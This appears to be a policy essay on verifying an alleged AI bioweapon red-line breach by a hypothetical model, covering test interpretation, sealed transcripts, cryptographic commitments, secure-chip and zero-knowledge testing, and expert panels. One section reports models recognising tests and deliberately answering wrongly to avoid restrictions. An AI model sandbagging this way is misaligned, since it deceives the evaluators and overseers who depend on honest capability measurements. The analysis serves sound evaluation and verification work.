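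Sceptics of AI-enabled biological weapons have long argued that written tests leave out hands-on skill, and the laboratory results support them. But Ho and Berg point out that some tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) isn't manual, and that experts don't consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles. Laboratory trials may also exaggerate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it because a determined attacker would work for longer than eight weeks.

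The accuser can answer much of this objection by claiming no more than the test measured. A high troubleshooting score supports the claim that a model gives expert advice on failed experiments, but not the claim that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

### From a passed test to a probability

Several imperfect tests can still add up to a strong case. Suppose that an assessor initially sees a 30 per cent chance that Corvid 3 is capable of giving a novice real help with a weapon. Halden's model then passes a battery of proxy tasks that 90 per cent of capable models pass, but only 20 per cent of incapable ones. (All these figures are invented.)

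Out of 100 models like Corvid 3, 30 would be capable, and 27 of those would pass. Of the 70 incapable models, 14 would also pass. So 27 of the 41 that pass are capable, and the assessor's confidence that Corvid 3 is capable should rise from 30 to about 66 per cent.

Cleared experts now put a few real hazardous questions to the model and seal the record. Suppose that 80 per cent of capable models pass this test and 5 per cent of incapable ones do. By Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief, the assessor multiplies the initial odds by the strength of each result:

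(30 ÷ 70) × (90 ÷ 20) × (80 ÷ 5) ≈ 31 to 1, or about 97 per cent

Running the harmless battery first also limits the danger, because the 59 models that fail it never take the hazardous test and so produce no dangerous text to guard. But the harmless battery misses three of the 30 capable models.

Multiplying the two results assumes that they are independent once we know whether the model is capable. Among incapable models, for example, those that passed the battery must be no more likely than the others to pass the sealed test. That assumption fails if the same irrelevant talent, such as fluent technical prose, helps models pass both tests. If every model able to pass the sealed test would also pass the battery, the battery adds nothing to the sealed result. In that case, 24 capable models and an average of 3.5 incapable ones would pass the sealed test. The assessor's confidence should then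 be about 87 per cent rather than 97, and the chance of a false accusation rises from 3 to 13 per cent.

The pass rates may be less reliable than the independence assumption. A tester might get the 20 per cent figure by running the battery on ten weak models and seeing two pass. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate would then run from about 2.5 to 56 per cent. Across that range, the assessor's confidence after the battery would fall from 94 to 41 per cent. Someone also had to decide that the ten models were incapable, presumably without giving them the hazardous test. A breach finding should therefore give the source of its pass rates and a range, because "97 per cent" on its own overstates the precision of the estimate.

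### Old questions and leaked answers

A test that nearly every model passes is saturated, so passing it provides very little evidence. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for RAND, an American research institute, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In a common version, the information from a question is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. A question that the candidate has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly provides about 13 times as much information as one with a 98 per cent chance.

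Ellison and colleagues found that many biology benchmark tasks are saturated and no longer informative, but that a harder group still separates today's models. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. Proxy tasks are therefore still useful if the saturated questions are discarded. An accuser who cites a high average from a saturated benchmark makes the case look stronger without adding useful evidence.

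Leaked questions cause a different problem, because they let an incapable model pass. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks in full online, and the researchers ended data collection early for one of the benchmarks. A model's training data may also include such questions. If leaks raised the pass rate of incapable models from 20 to 60 per cent in the Corvid example, passing the battery would raise the assessor's confidence only from 30 to 39 per cent. Testers can write new questions for each case and compare the model's scores on the new and old ones. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model had memorised answers to the old ones.

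### Models that recognise a test

A refusal is visible in the transcript, but deliberate wrong answers look like ignorance. Models gave such answers in experiments that Bengio and colleagues described, where a high score would have brought restrictions.

Such underperformance weakens a claim of innocence most. If every model tries its best, failing the battery should cut the assessor's confidence that Corvid 3 is capable from 30 to 5 per cent. If half of all capable models recognise the battery and fail on purpose, the same failure should cut it only to about 23 per cent, so Halden could hardly claim that the test had cleared its model. Passing would also raise the assessor's confidence less, to 49 per cent instead of 66, because incapable models would make up a larger share of those that pass.

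A model may be less likely to hide what it can do when the task is harmless. Disguising a dangerous task is less reliable. Liu and colleagues worded the prompt about suppliers' checks to conceal its purpose, but several models recognized the purpose and refused. In a trial with human participants, the model receives beginners' questions over weeks, which look much less like an exam. Saturated questions also become useful again, because a leading model that suddenly fails easy ones is probably refusing or deliberately underperforming.

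Testers can also run the same set of tests twice, once with a statement that high scores will lead to restrictions and once without it. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the company can no longer rely on the lower one. The gap shows only that the model's performance depends on the stated consequences, which doesn't prove that the model crossed a red line.

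## Sealing transcripts and placing evidence in escrow

A gap between two runs of a test helps the government only if Halden accepts the government's account of both runs. Halden could say that the tester edited the transcripts, left out refusals or used a different model. The government cannot safely publish the transcripts to prove otherwise, but it can seal them. A sealed transcript is a full record of a test, stored so that anyone who later opens it can tell whether somebody has changed it. The tester records the session, publishes a short digital fingerprint of the record, encrypts the record, stores copies in several places and divides the key among people with different interests. This is a form of escrow, in which third parties hold evidence and release it only under stated conditions.

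The record should include every prompt, answer, refusal and crash, along with the model version, the safeguard settings and the times. Ideally it would also let Halden repeat the session exactly, which is hard because the same model can answer the same question differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six obstacles to exact repetition. One is that some models process several users' questions together, so one user's answer can depend on what the others asked. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove all six, for example by saving the random numbers the model used and replaying whole batches of questions. They estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model, so Halden could not plausibly claim that keeping logs is too expensive.

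### Fingerprints and timestamps

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. The government can therefore publish the hash as a commitment without revealing the transcript. A panel member who receives the transcript a year later can run the formula again and check that the hashes match.

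An outsider could guess the contents of a short transcript, such as a standard question and a one-line refusal, by hashing likely versions until one matched. The tester prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does in a scheme for valuing AI training data.

In April 2026, Anthropic used commitments for its own dangerous findings. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and more than 99 per cent of them were still unfixed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) printed 15 hashes of flaw reports and attack programs. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of warning the software's maintainers. Later publication works for software flaws because a repair removes most of the danger.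 For a weapon plan, the government would instead have to open its commitment in front of a cleared panel.

A commitment also needs a date that nobody can alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log that people can add to but not rewrite, timestamped by a trusted authority before any dispute arises. Sending the hash to Halden and several governments on the same day would serve nearly the same purpose. Because the date of a test can help identify an informant, a testing body could publish a hash every day, whether or not it has tested anything.

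### One fingerprint for 4,096 transcripts

Suppose the Corvid 3 test produced 4,096 transcripts. The government could publish 4,096 hashes, but a Merkle tree lets it publish just one. The tester hashes every transcript, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048. Pairing and hashing again leaves 1,024, and after 12 rounds one hash remains, called the root. A change to any transcript would change its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

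To check one transcript, a panel member hashes it and combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each of 12 rounds. If the final hash matches the published root, the transcript was in the archive on the day of publication. The panel member doesn't need to see the other 4,095 transcripts. Doubling the archive would add only one hash to the check.

Public logs called Certificate Transparency already use Merkle trees to protect billions of the certificates that identify websites, according to *Right to History* (2026). The paper also cites a design that needs only three kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

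### Splitting the key

The US National Security Agency (NSA) advised companies to encrypt AI outputs and logs and to keep the keys in a dedicated hardware device, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024). One device with one owner is not enough for evidence in a dispute, because the owner could secretly open the archive or refuse to open it.

Secret sharing divides the key so that any three of five holders can rebuild it and any two cannot. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, but a parabola needs three. Suppose that the key is the number 7. The tester picks a random parabola with a height of 7 at x = 0, for example:

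y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five holders receive the curve's heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of them can work out the curve and therefore the key. The first three holders would calculate the key as (3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 34 = 7. Two holders cannot do this, because many parabolas pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two shares leave every possible key equally likely.

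If every key holder must supply their part of the key, losing one part makes the sealed material unreadable. This happened in the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election, which required all three trustees to supply their parts. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that one trustee lost his, so nobody could read the result and the association had to annul the vote. It then switched to a system that needs any two of the three parts, according to heise online's *WTF*.

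Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing a share and a 5 per cent chance of letting a thief copy it, and that these failures are independent. If there are three holders and all three shares are needed, the archive has a 14 per cent chance of becoming unreadable, and a thief has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being able to open it. If there are five holders and any three shares are enough, each risk is about 1 in 860. The second arrangement protects less well against theft but makes it much more likely that the panel can read the evidence when it needs to. The holders also need training, since Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) found that election trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. A rehearsal with a dummy archive would show whether the holders can still find their shares.

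Each transcript should also have its own key. Otherwise, three holders who meet to open a single transcript would unlock all 4,096.

### Opening 60 at random

Before the test, the government should publish the conditions for opening the archive: who may request access, who will read the transcripts, where they will read them, and what they may take away. It should also set a deadline for the holders to answer requests, since never answering amounts to refusal.

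The panel could read everything, but that would expose its members to a great deal of dangerous text. It can open a random sample instead. Suppose that 5 per cent of the records are faulty, for instance because someone removed part of a prompt. The chance that 60 random transcripts include no faulty one is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6 per cent

Finding no faults in 60 randomly chosen transcripts is good evidence that fewer than 5 per cent are faulty, but weak evidence about rarer faults. If 1 per cent were faulty, a sample of 60 would miss them all 55 per cent of the time. If the accusation depends on one forged transcript, the sample would include it only 1.5 per cent of the time. The panel therefore has to open every transcript the accuser relies on and use the random sample to check the rest.

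The draw must come after the commitment. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking how a company trained a model, the auditors choose what to inspect only once the company can no longer change its records. Baker and colleagues describe how, under a fixed rule such as opening every transcript whose hash falls in a certain range, a cheat could make tiny changes to a file until its hash fell outside the range. Halden and the government could each commit to a random number, reveal it after the root is public, and use the two numbers together to make the draw. If nobody can produce a transcript selected in the draw, the panel should count it as faulty.

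### What a commitment does not prove

Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A commitment shows only that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since, so a tester could invent a transcript, seal it an hour later, and the commitment would still verify. To guard against this, Halden and the tester can log the session separately and exchange hashes before either sees the other's log. If the logs match, a forgery would have required both sides to cooperate. This does not work if Halden has no log, so testers should not opt out of data storage, as some companies allow customers to do.

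Missing runs are harder to spot, because every transcript in the archive may be genuine. If an incapable model passes a test by luck one time in 20, a tester who runs the test 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to seal. Testers can prevent this by registering their runs beforehand, as Hong and colleagues did with the design of their laboratory trial. The testers write down the questions, the number of runs, the scoring and the stopping rule, then publish a commitment to that plan. The plan itself can stay secret until the test is over. If every run is numbered, a missing run leaves a gap. A tester could still rehearse under another name before registering, and perhaps only Halden's access records would reveal it.

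A sealed transcript also does not prove which model wrote the answers. A conversation with Corvid 2, or with an altered copy of Corvid 3, could look the same. Halden can help by countersigning each answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a system in which the provider publishes a hash of its model and sends each user a commitment along with the answer. The commitment covers the numbers from which the model chose its words, so an auditor can later check whether they fit the published model. The countersignature has to be automatic, since a company that reads a dangerous answer first has a strong reason not to sign. Automatic signing also lets a government test the model without announcing itself. Halden could still sign falsely, so an attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which model it ran, would also be useful.

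### How chemical weapons inspectors do it

Inspectors have long dealt with these problems when handling physical evidence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the global ban on such weapons, says its inspectors divide a sample into eight parts. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and set aside five in case they need outside analysis. At least two independent laboratories carry out any outside analysis. The inspected state can test its own part, so an inspector who tampered with the others would risk exposure.

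According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, outside laboratories in any member state can apply for designation, but they must pass regular tests that cover the chain of custody (the record of who held a sample and when) as well as the chemistry. A laboratory that fails may lose the right to receive real samples. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on which case. This protects the laboratories from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether they were independent.

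The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a month-long trial of sample transport and handling involving four laboratories. An AI escrow could run a similar exercise by sending evaluation institutes practice archives with known errors and excluding any that missed the errors.

Chemical samples can degrade, so the OPCW's scientific advisers have had to study how long stored ones give credible results. A digital transcript can last indefinitely, but every copy is another that could be stolen. Unless Halden already has the dangerous text in its logs, it should receive the hash and an encrypted copy. Good custody also cannot settle what evidence means, which OPCW inspectors later disagreed about in the case of Douma, Syria.

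### Who holds the archive, and who might steal it

Neither party should control the archive. Halden could delete it, and the government could open only the parts that suit its case. A national AI institute has the technical skill but answers to one government. The OPCW has experience of custody, but its mandate is limited to chemical weapons. Splitting the key avoids the need for one custodian whom everyone trusts. The five shares could go to the accusing government, Halden, an institute in a third country, an international organisation and a court registry. Opening the archive would take three shares, so neither Halden nor the government could open it, or block its opening, without help from two other holders.

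Storing the transcripts together would let a thief take the most dangerous answers all at once. Even if each transcript were as long as a novel, all 4,096 would fit on a memory stick. The company's own servers may not be safe enough to hold them. In December 2026, Daily Sabah carried a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Even full compliance with level 3 would not solve this, because the 262 controls listed for that level in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*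 (2026) are designed to stop organised criminals and insiders.

The scale concerns model weights, which are harder to protect than an archive because companies use them all day. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the Financial Times that better security would require isolating systems from outside networks and limiting staff access, and The Free Press Journal notes that such measures could slow development. Nobody needs to work with sealed transcripts every day, so custodians can keep them offline with little disruption.

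Encryption limits the damage from a theft, but a thief can keep the data until better methods of breaking the encryption are available. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A weapon plan could still be useful in 20 years. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) describes a joint statement in which American agencies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

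Two days before that statement, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The attack has no practical consequences for current systems, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that independent reviewers nevertheless advised combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. An escrow can avoid part of the problem by delivering the shares by hand, since a thief who steals two shares learns nothing about the key, however powerful their computer is. The encrypted files remain a long-term risk, which is a reason not to keep them forever.

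### When to destroy it

Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might store ordinary usage data for only a few days when checks find no discrepancies. But a test archive has to last at least until the accused has no appeals left. The custodians can delete most of the transcripts sooner if they keep the hashes of the deleted files, and the remaining transcripts will still match the root.

Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. But if at least three of the five holders destroy their shares of the key and no copy of the key survives, all the encrypted copies, including stolen ones, become unreadable for as long as the encryption holds. Representatives of both sides should watch the destruction and sign a record of it. Nobody will be able to correct an expert's misjudgment of a transcript afterwards, so Halden should be able to postpone the destruction while it disputes the finding.

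## Testing a model without exposing its weights or the test questions

Halden will not hand over Corvid 3's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy could run it without paying Halden or strip out its safeguards. The government is keeping its hazardous questions from Halden because they might help someone build a weapon, and because Halden could train the model to refuse them. Testing through Halden's public service protects the weights, but Halden can read every question and the government can't tell which model is answering.

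### A guarded room or a neutral building

The simplest arrangement needs no new technology. A tester takes the questions to Halden's premises and runs them on a machine that both sides have disconnected from every network. Halden's staff make sure that no weights leave, while the tester makes sure that no questions stay behind, for instance by watching the staff shred the machine's disks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet.

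Halden could still load a version of Corvid 3 that it had trained to do badly on weapons questions. The tester can make this harder by choosing a server from the live service without warning, or by comparing a hash of the loaded weights with one that Halden published earlier. But Halden's own software would calculate that hash, and Halden could program it to report the published hash regardless of which weights were loaded.

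On neutral ground, the test would run on a machine that Halden doesn't control. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software rival states have inspected together. Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters" of chips that the parties guard jointly. Halden would have to send its weights off-site, so it would need to trust the guards as well as the machines. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed trusted clusters among the things that still had to be built, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

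### The test inside a chip

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor. It encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what runs there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and a prototype of a test that uses one. With Halden and the government as the two parties, the test would work as follows.

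1. Both sides inspect the software that will run the test, which is public, and calculate its hash.
2. The chip starts that software in the sealed area, hashes what it has loaded and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. It signs the hash and the public key with a secret key that belongs to the manufacturer's system. The signed statement is the attestation.
3. Halden and the government each compare the hash with their own and check the manufacturer's signature. Each can also send a random number for the chip to include, which, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* explains, stops anyone from replaying an old attestation.
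4. Halden encrypts the weights so that only the sealed area can open them. The government does the same with its questions and marking program.
5. The marking program puts the questions to the model in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps both sides' code away from the rest of the system.
6. One overall score comes out. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the score to the hashes of the weights, questions and marking program, and the parties publish it in a log.
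7. The sealed area has no permanent storage, so everything else disappears when the session ends.

A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, because it has only 101 possible values and seven bits can distinguish 128. Even a marking program designed to leak the weights could reveal almost nothing about them through the score.

Destroying the rest works better for a routine audit than for an accusation, because if Corvid 3 gets an alarming score, Halden will want to see the answers and nobody will have them. The software could instead encrypt the transcripts for the escrow before it shuts down and include their hash in the signed statement.

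The score also has to apply to the product Halden sells. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights in a sealed area during both evaluation and ordinary use, so that the hashes can be compared. For Corvid 3, the hashed code would have to include the filters.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues used the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and compressed it to fit. It produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models. In the sealed area, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for an ordinary processor without the sealed area.

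A GPU with its own sealed mode would add much less overhead, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to be perhaps five times. Nvidia's H100 has such a mode. But current versions are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

### Why a state might beat the chip

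The signed statement can be trusted only if the chip's signing key stays secret, because someone who extracted the key could sign a statement for any model and any score. Researchers have found several ways to attack sealed areas, some of which involve observing side effects of the computation or interfering with memory. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the H100's declared protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

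Cloud customers can usually accept that exclusion, since a cloud company has little reason to physically tamper with its own machines. In a dispute over a red line, the accused may own the data centre and have the support of a government's laboratories. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. The AViD summary reaches a similar conclusion about attestations from a data centre that the adversary controls.

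Another problem is that the verifier must trust the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification built into chips. A Chinese ministry that accepted an attestation from an Nvidia chip would have to trust an American company and trust that the American government had not obtained its keys.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from different manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a forged result less likely but theft more likely, because an attacker must break every chip to forge matching results but only one to steal the weights or questions. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each of two chips, independently, the chance of forgery is 1 per cent and the chance of theft is 19 per cent.

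In one of the two large verification studies of 2025, Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. In the other, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but those that depend on hardware will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially.

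Both studies address a harder problem than proving a single breach. A treaty inspector has to show that no forbidden model is running anywhere in a country, while the government in the Corvid case only has to prove a breach involving one named model on one machine. A guarded room is already available for that, and a chip's attestation can add to the evidence as long as nobody treats it as conclusive.

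### How to check a warhead without seeing it

Arms control experts worked on a similar problem decades earlier. An inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead, but a radiation measurement detailed enough to prove it would also reveal the design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on systems with an information barrier. In these systems, the detector and its computer sit in a closed box. The computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

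As with a sealed chip, the host country fears that the box leaks secrets, and the inspector fears that somebody has rigged it to show a pass. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick one for the measurement and another to take apart.

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed avoiding the secret measurement altogether. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, perhaps from a missile on active duty, and compares other objects with it. Neutrons pass through each object to an array of detectors, which would normally record a revealing picture. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the reverse of the expected picture.

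Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a particular detector. The host preloads that detector with a count of 700, so the final count is about 1,000. The host preloads every other detector so that it also ends at about 1,000, and the inspector sees a uniform image. A decoy that let 450 neutrons through would produce a count of about 1,150. The excess of 150 is far larger than the normal random variation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000).

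The host could try to hide the decoy by preloading 550 instead. But the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which goes behind the reference and which behind the object under test. Half the time, the doctored set goes behind the reference and reveals the fraud. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, a cheat would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of not being caught. The detectors can be droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. The test protects secrets only if the host is honest, since a decoy's picture would show where it differs from the real thing.

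### Proving a computation

The warhead scheme is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a model, the statement would be that weights matching a published fingerprint produced a given reply to a given prompt.

In outline, the company's computer records every step of the calculation and encodes the record as a curve, like the parabola that splits a key but with far more terms. The company commits to the curve. The checker then picks random points and tests whether the curve obeys the equations for the model's arithmetic there. Two different curves whose highest power is *d* can cross at most *d* times, so a false record can match a correct one at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and there are two billion possible points, one check would miss an error at most once in 2,000 times. Real systems make the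 chance far smaller, and add random numbers so that the checked points reveal nothing about the weights.

Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would have taken more than 18 days to prove.

Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 when running Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving takes between 72 and 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That rules out proving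 every customer's conversation, but one GPU could prove 4,096 transcripts of 1,024 tokens each in less than 11 hours.

The proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but the parties still have to trust the mathematics and the checking software. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, formal proofs and code all match. A government could write its own checker. Halden would worry about secrecy. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

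FlashProve would be hard to use on an answer a model has already given, because it proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 stored ordinary replies matched the provable version's first-choice token at every position. In *Sable*, a paper on a rival system, Solberg (2026) reports that the two versions' first choices differ at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts. If those differences were independent, only about one in 1,100 replies of 100 tokens would match completely. FlashProve can apply a looser standard, but that leaves more room to alter words in a transcript. It also accepts a reply that has been cut short, so a company could remove the incriminating end of an answer and still have a valid proof.

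A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stopped. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights anyone can already download.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version by checking random samples of what the commercial service actually computed. The method is meant to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model. Under the method's default settings, a company could replace almost half the tokens in every response and still pass. Customers might accept that risk, but an accuser cannot rely on a proof with that much tolerance, because changing a few words can turn a useless weapon plan into a working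 one.

### Matching and judging

A warhead inspector only has to find out whether two objects are the same. Hashes and proofs can check a model's identity in the same way, and a program can match multiple-choice answers to a key. But it takes judgement to decide whether a long answer about a weapon is correct and whether it offers more than a search engine would. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an agreed marking program gave the answer 90 out of 100, but not that the score was right.

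Even simple marking can go wrong in ways that a single score doesn't show. The compressed model that Schnabl and colleagues tested got 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, but 57.4 per cent once they excluded answers that the marking program could not read. The parties should therefore agree to release a few more numbers, including the counts of refusals and unreadable answers, which reveal nothing dangerous.

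Another AI model could mark the long answers inside the sealed area. Halden and the government would first test it openly on harmless answers, compare its marks with human experts' marks, and fix its version with a hash. But a model that marks ordinary biology well might still mark answers about weapons wrongly. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of a model may stay unverifiable even after engineers have solved the security problems, because the science of evaluation is immature. People with the right expertise still have to read any answer that decides the case.

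## Choosing an expert panel that rival states accept

Someone has to choose the experts who read the answers that nobody else may see. Suppose the accusing government and Halden's home government are rivals, as the United States and China are. Each will suspect any expert the other proposes, and each can withhold its evidence if it dislikes the panel. They should agree on how to pick members before there is a case, because once there is one, each will know which rules would help it.

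### Nominations, strikes and the chair

In arbitration, each side usually names a member or two, and those members or an outside official choose the rest. A government with its own nominee on the panel knows that somebody will read its evidence sympathetically. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has worked this way since 1981, with three members from Iran, three from the United States and three from other countries. It has settled thousands of claims between hostile countries, though in 1984 two Iranian members assaulted a Swedish colleague and Iran had to replace them.

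Nominees tend to side with whoever nominated them. The arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg reviewed about 150 investment disputes in 2010 and found that nearly every dissent came from the losing side's nominee. To limit such bias, the World Trade Organization keeps citizens of the disputing countries off its panels unless the parties agree otherwise. Its secretariat proposes panelists, and the parties may oppose them only for compelling reasons. If the parties don't agree on a panel within 20 days, the Director-General can appoint one. This avoids deadlock, but both governments have to trust the Director-General.

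Inspectorates choose inspectors from a list that they draw up before any dispute. A member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can reject an inspector on the list, but once the organisation has announced an inspection, the inspected state cannot remove anyone from the team. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives states more freedom to reject inspectors. Its rules let Iran withdraw its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in 2023.

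A right to strike names reassures both sides, but it can leave a panel without anyone who understands the evidence. If only four of the 20 neutral experts on a list can judge whether a weapon plan would work, a government with five strikes could remove all four. Separate lists for each speciality, with one or two strikes on each, would prevent this.

A panel needs several kinds of expert to judge the five propositions. An engineer can establish which model the tester used, a weapons scientist can say whether the output works, a specialist in trials can assess uplift, and a lawyer can interpret the limit. But most people who know how weapons work learned it in a weapon state's laboratories, and many experts on advanced models have worked for the companies that sell them. Very strict rules on independence would exclude many of the people best able to spot a mistake. The panel could let these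 specialists answer written questions without giving them a vote.

The chair decides when to ask for more evidence and when to stop, so a chair from a third country is safest for a single case. Alternating the chair between the two rivals treats them equally and suits long technical projects, but in a short case whoever presides at the end has an advantage.

### A clearance from one government is no use to the other

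A security clearance is one government's decision to trust a person with its secrets, and that government can prosecute the person for a leak. Allies often recognise each other's clearances, but rivals do not, and US officials would probably treat a Chinese clearance as a reason for suspicion. Harack and colleagues say the central political challenge for some AI agreements is a "transparency–security tradeoff", in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

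One solution is a treaty under which panel members owe secrecy to the panel itself. OPCW staff sign similar secrecy agreements, which last for their employment and five years afterwards. An AI treaty would need a longer period for a weapon plan. It should also forbid governments to question their own nationals on the panel about the evidence, and require governments to prosecute leaks. All the panel members could then read and discuss the same file. The treaty would be hard to enforce, because the government that has to prosecute a leak may be the one that received it.

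The other solution is to show the evidence in separate rooms, each open to different people. In the Corvid case, the accuser's nominee would not see Halden's safeguard settings, and the home government's nominee would not see intelligence about the tip-off. The WTO has used a commercial version, which lets only approved persons see trade secrets. Separate rooms require less trust, but each government's nominee would vote on a case after reading only part of it. The neutral panelists could read everything, which would give both governments' intelligence services a strong reason to spy on them. If the accused is shut out of a room, a lawyer called a special advocate can argue on their behalf, but usually cannot discuss the secret evidence with them.

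Panel members could read the evidence in a neutral building, leaving their phones outside and their notes in a safe. Sending copies to each capital would let experts use their own laboratories and consult their colleagues, but the risk of theft makes the neutral building clearly better for hazardous evidence.

Members also need to know what they may tell their governments. Total silence is the simplest rule, but a government that supplied a panel member will want some information before it accepts a finding against its own company. The panel could send both governments the same short progress report at the same time, and members questioned at home could refer officials to it.

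### How the United States and Russia avoided the problem

The Trilateral Initiative, a joint warhead project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA, needed an information barrier partly because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. So neither power could show a warhead's design to IAEA inspectors from non-nuclear countries, even if it trusted them.

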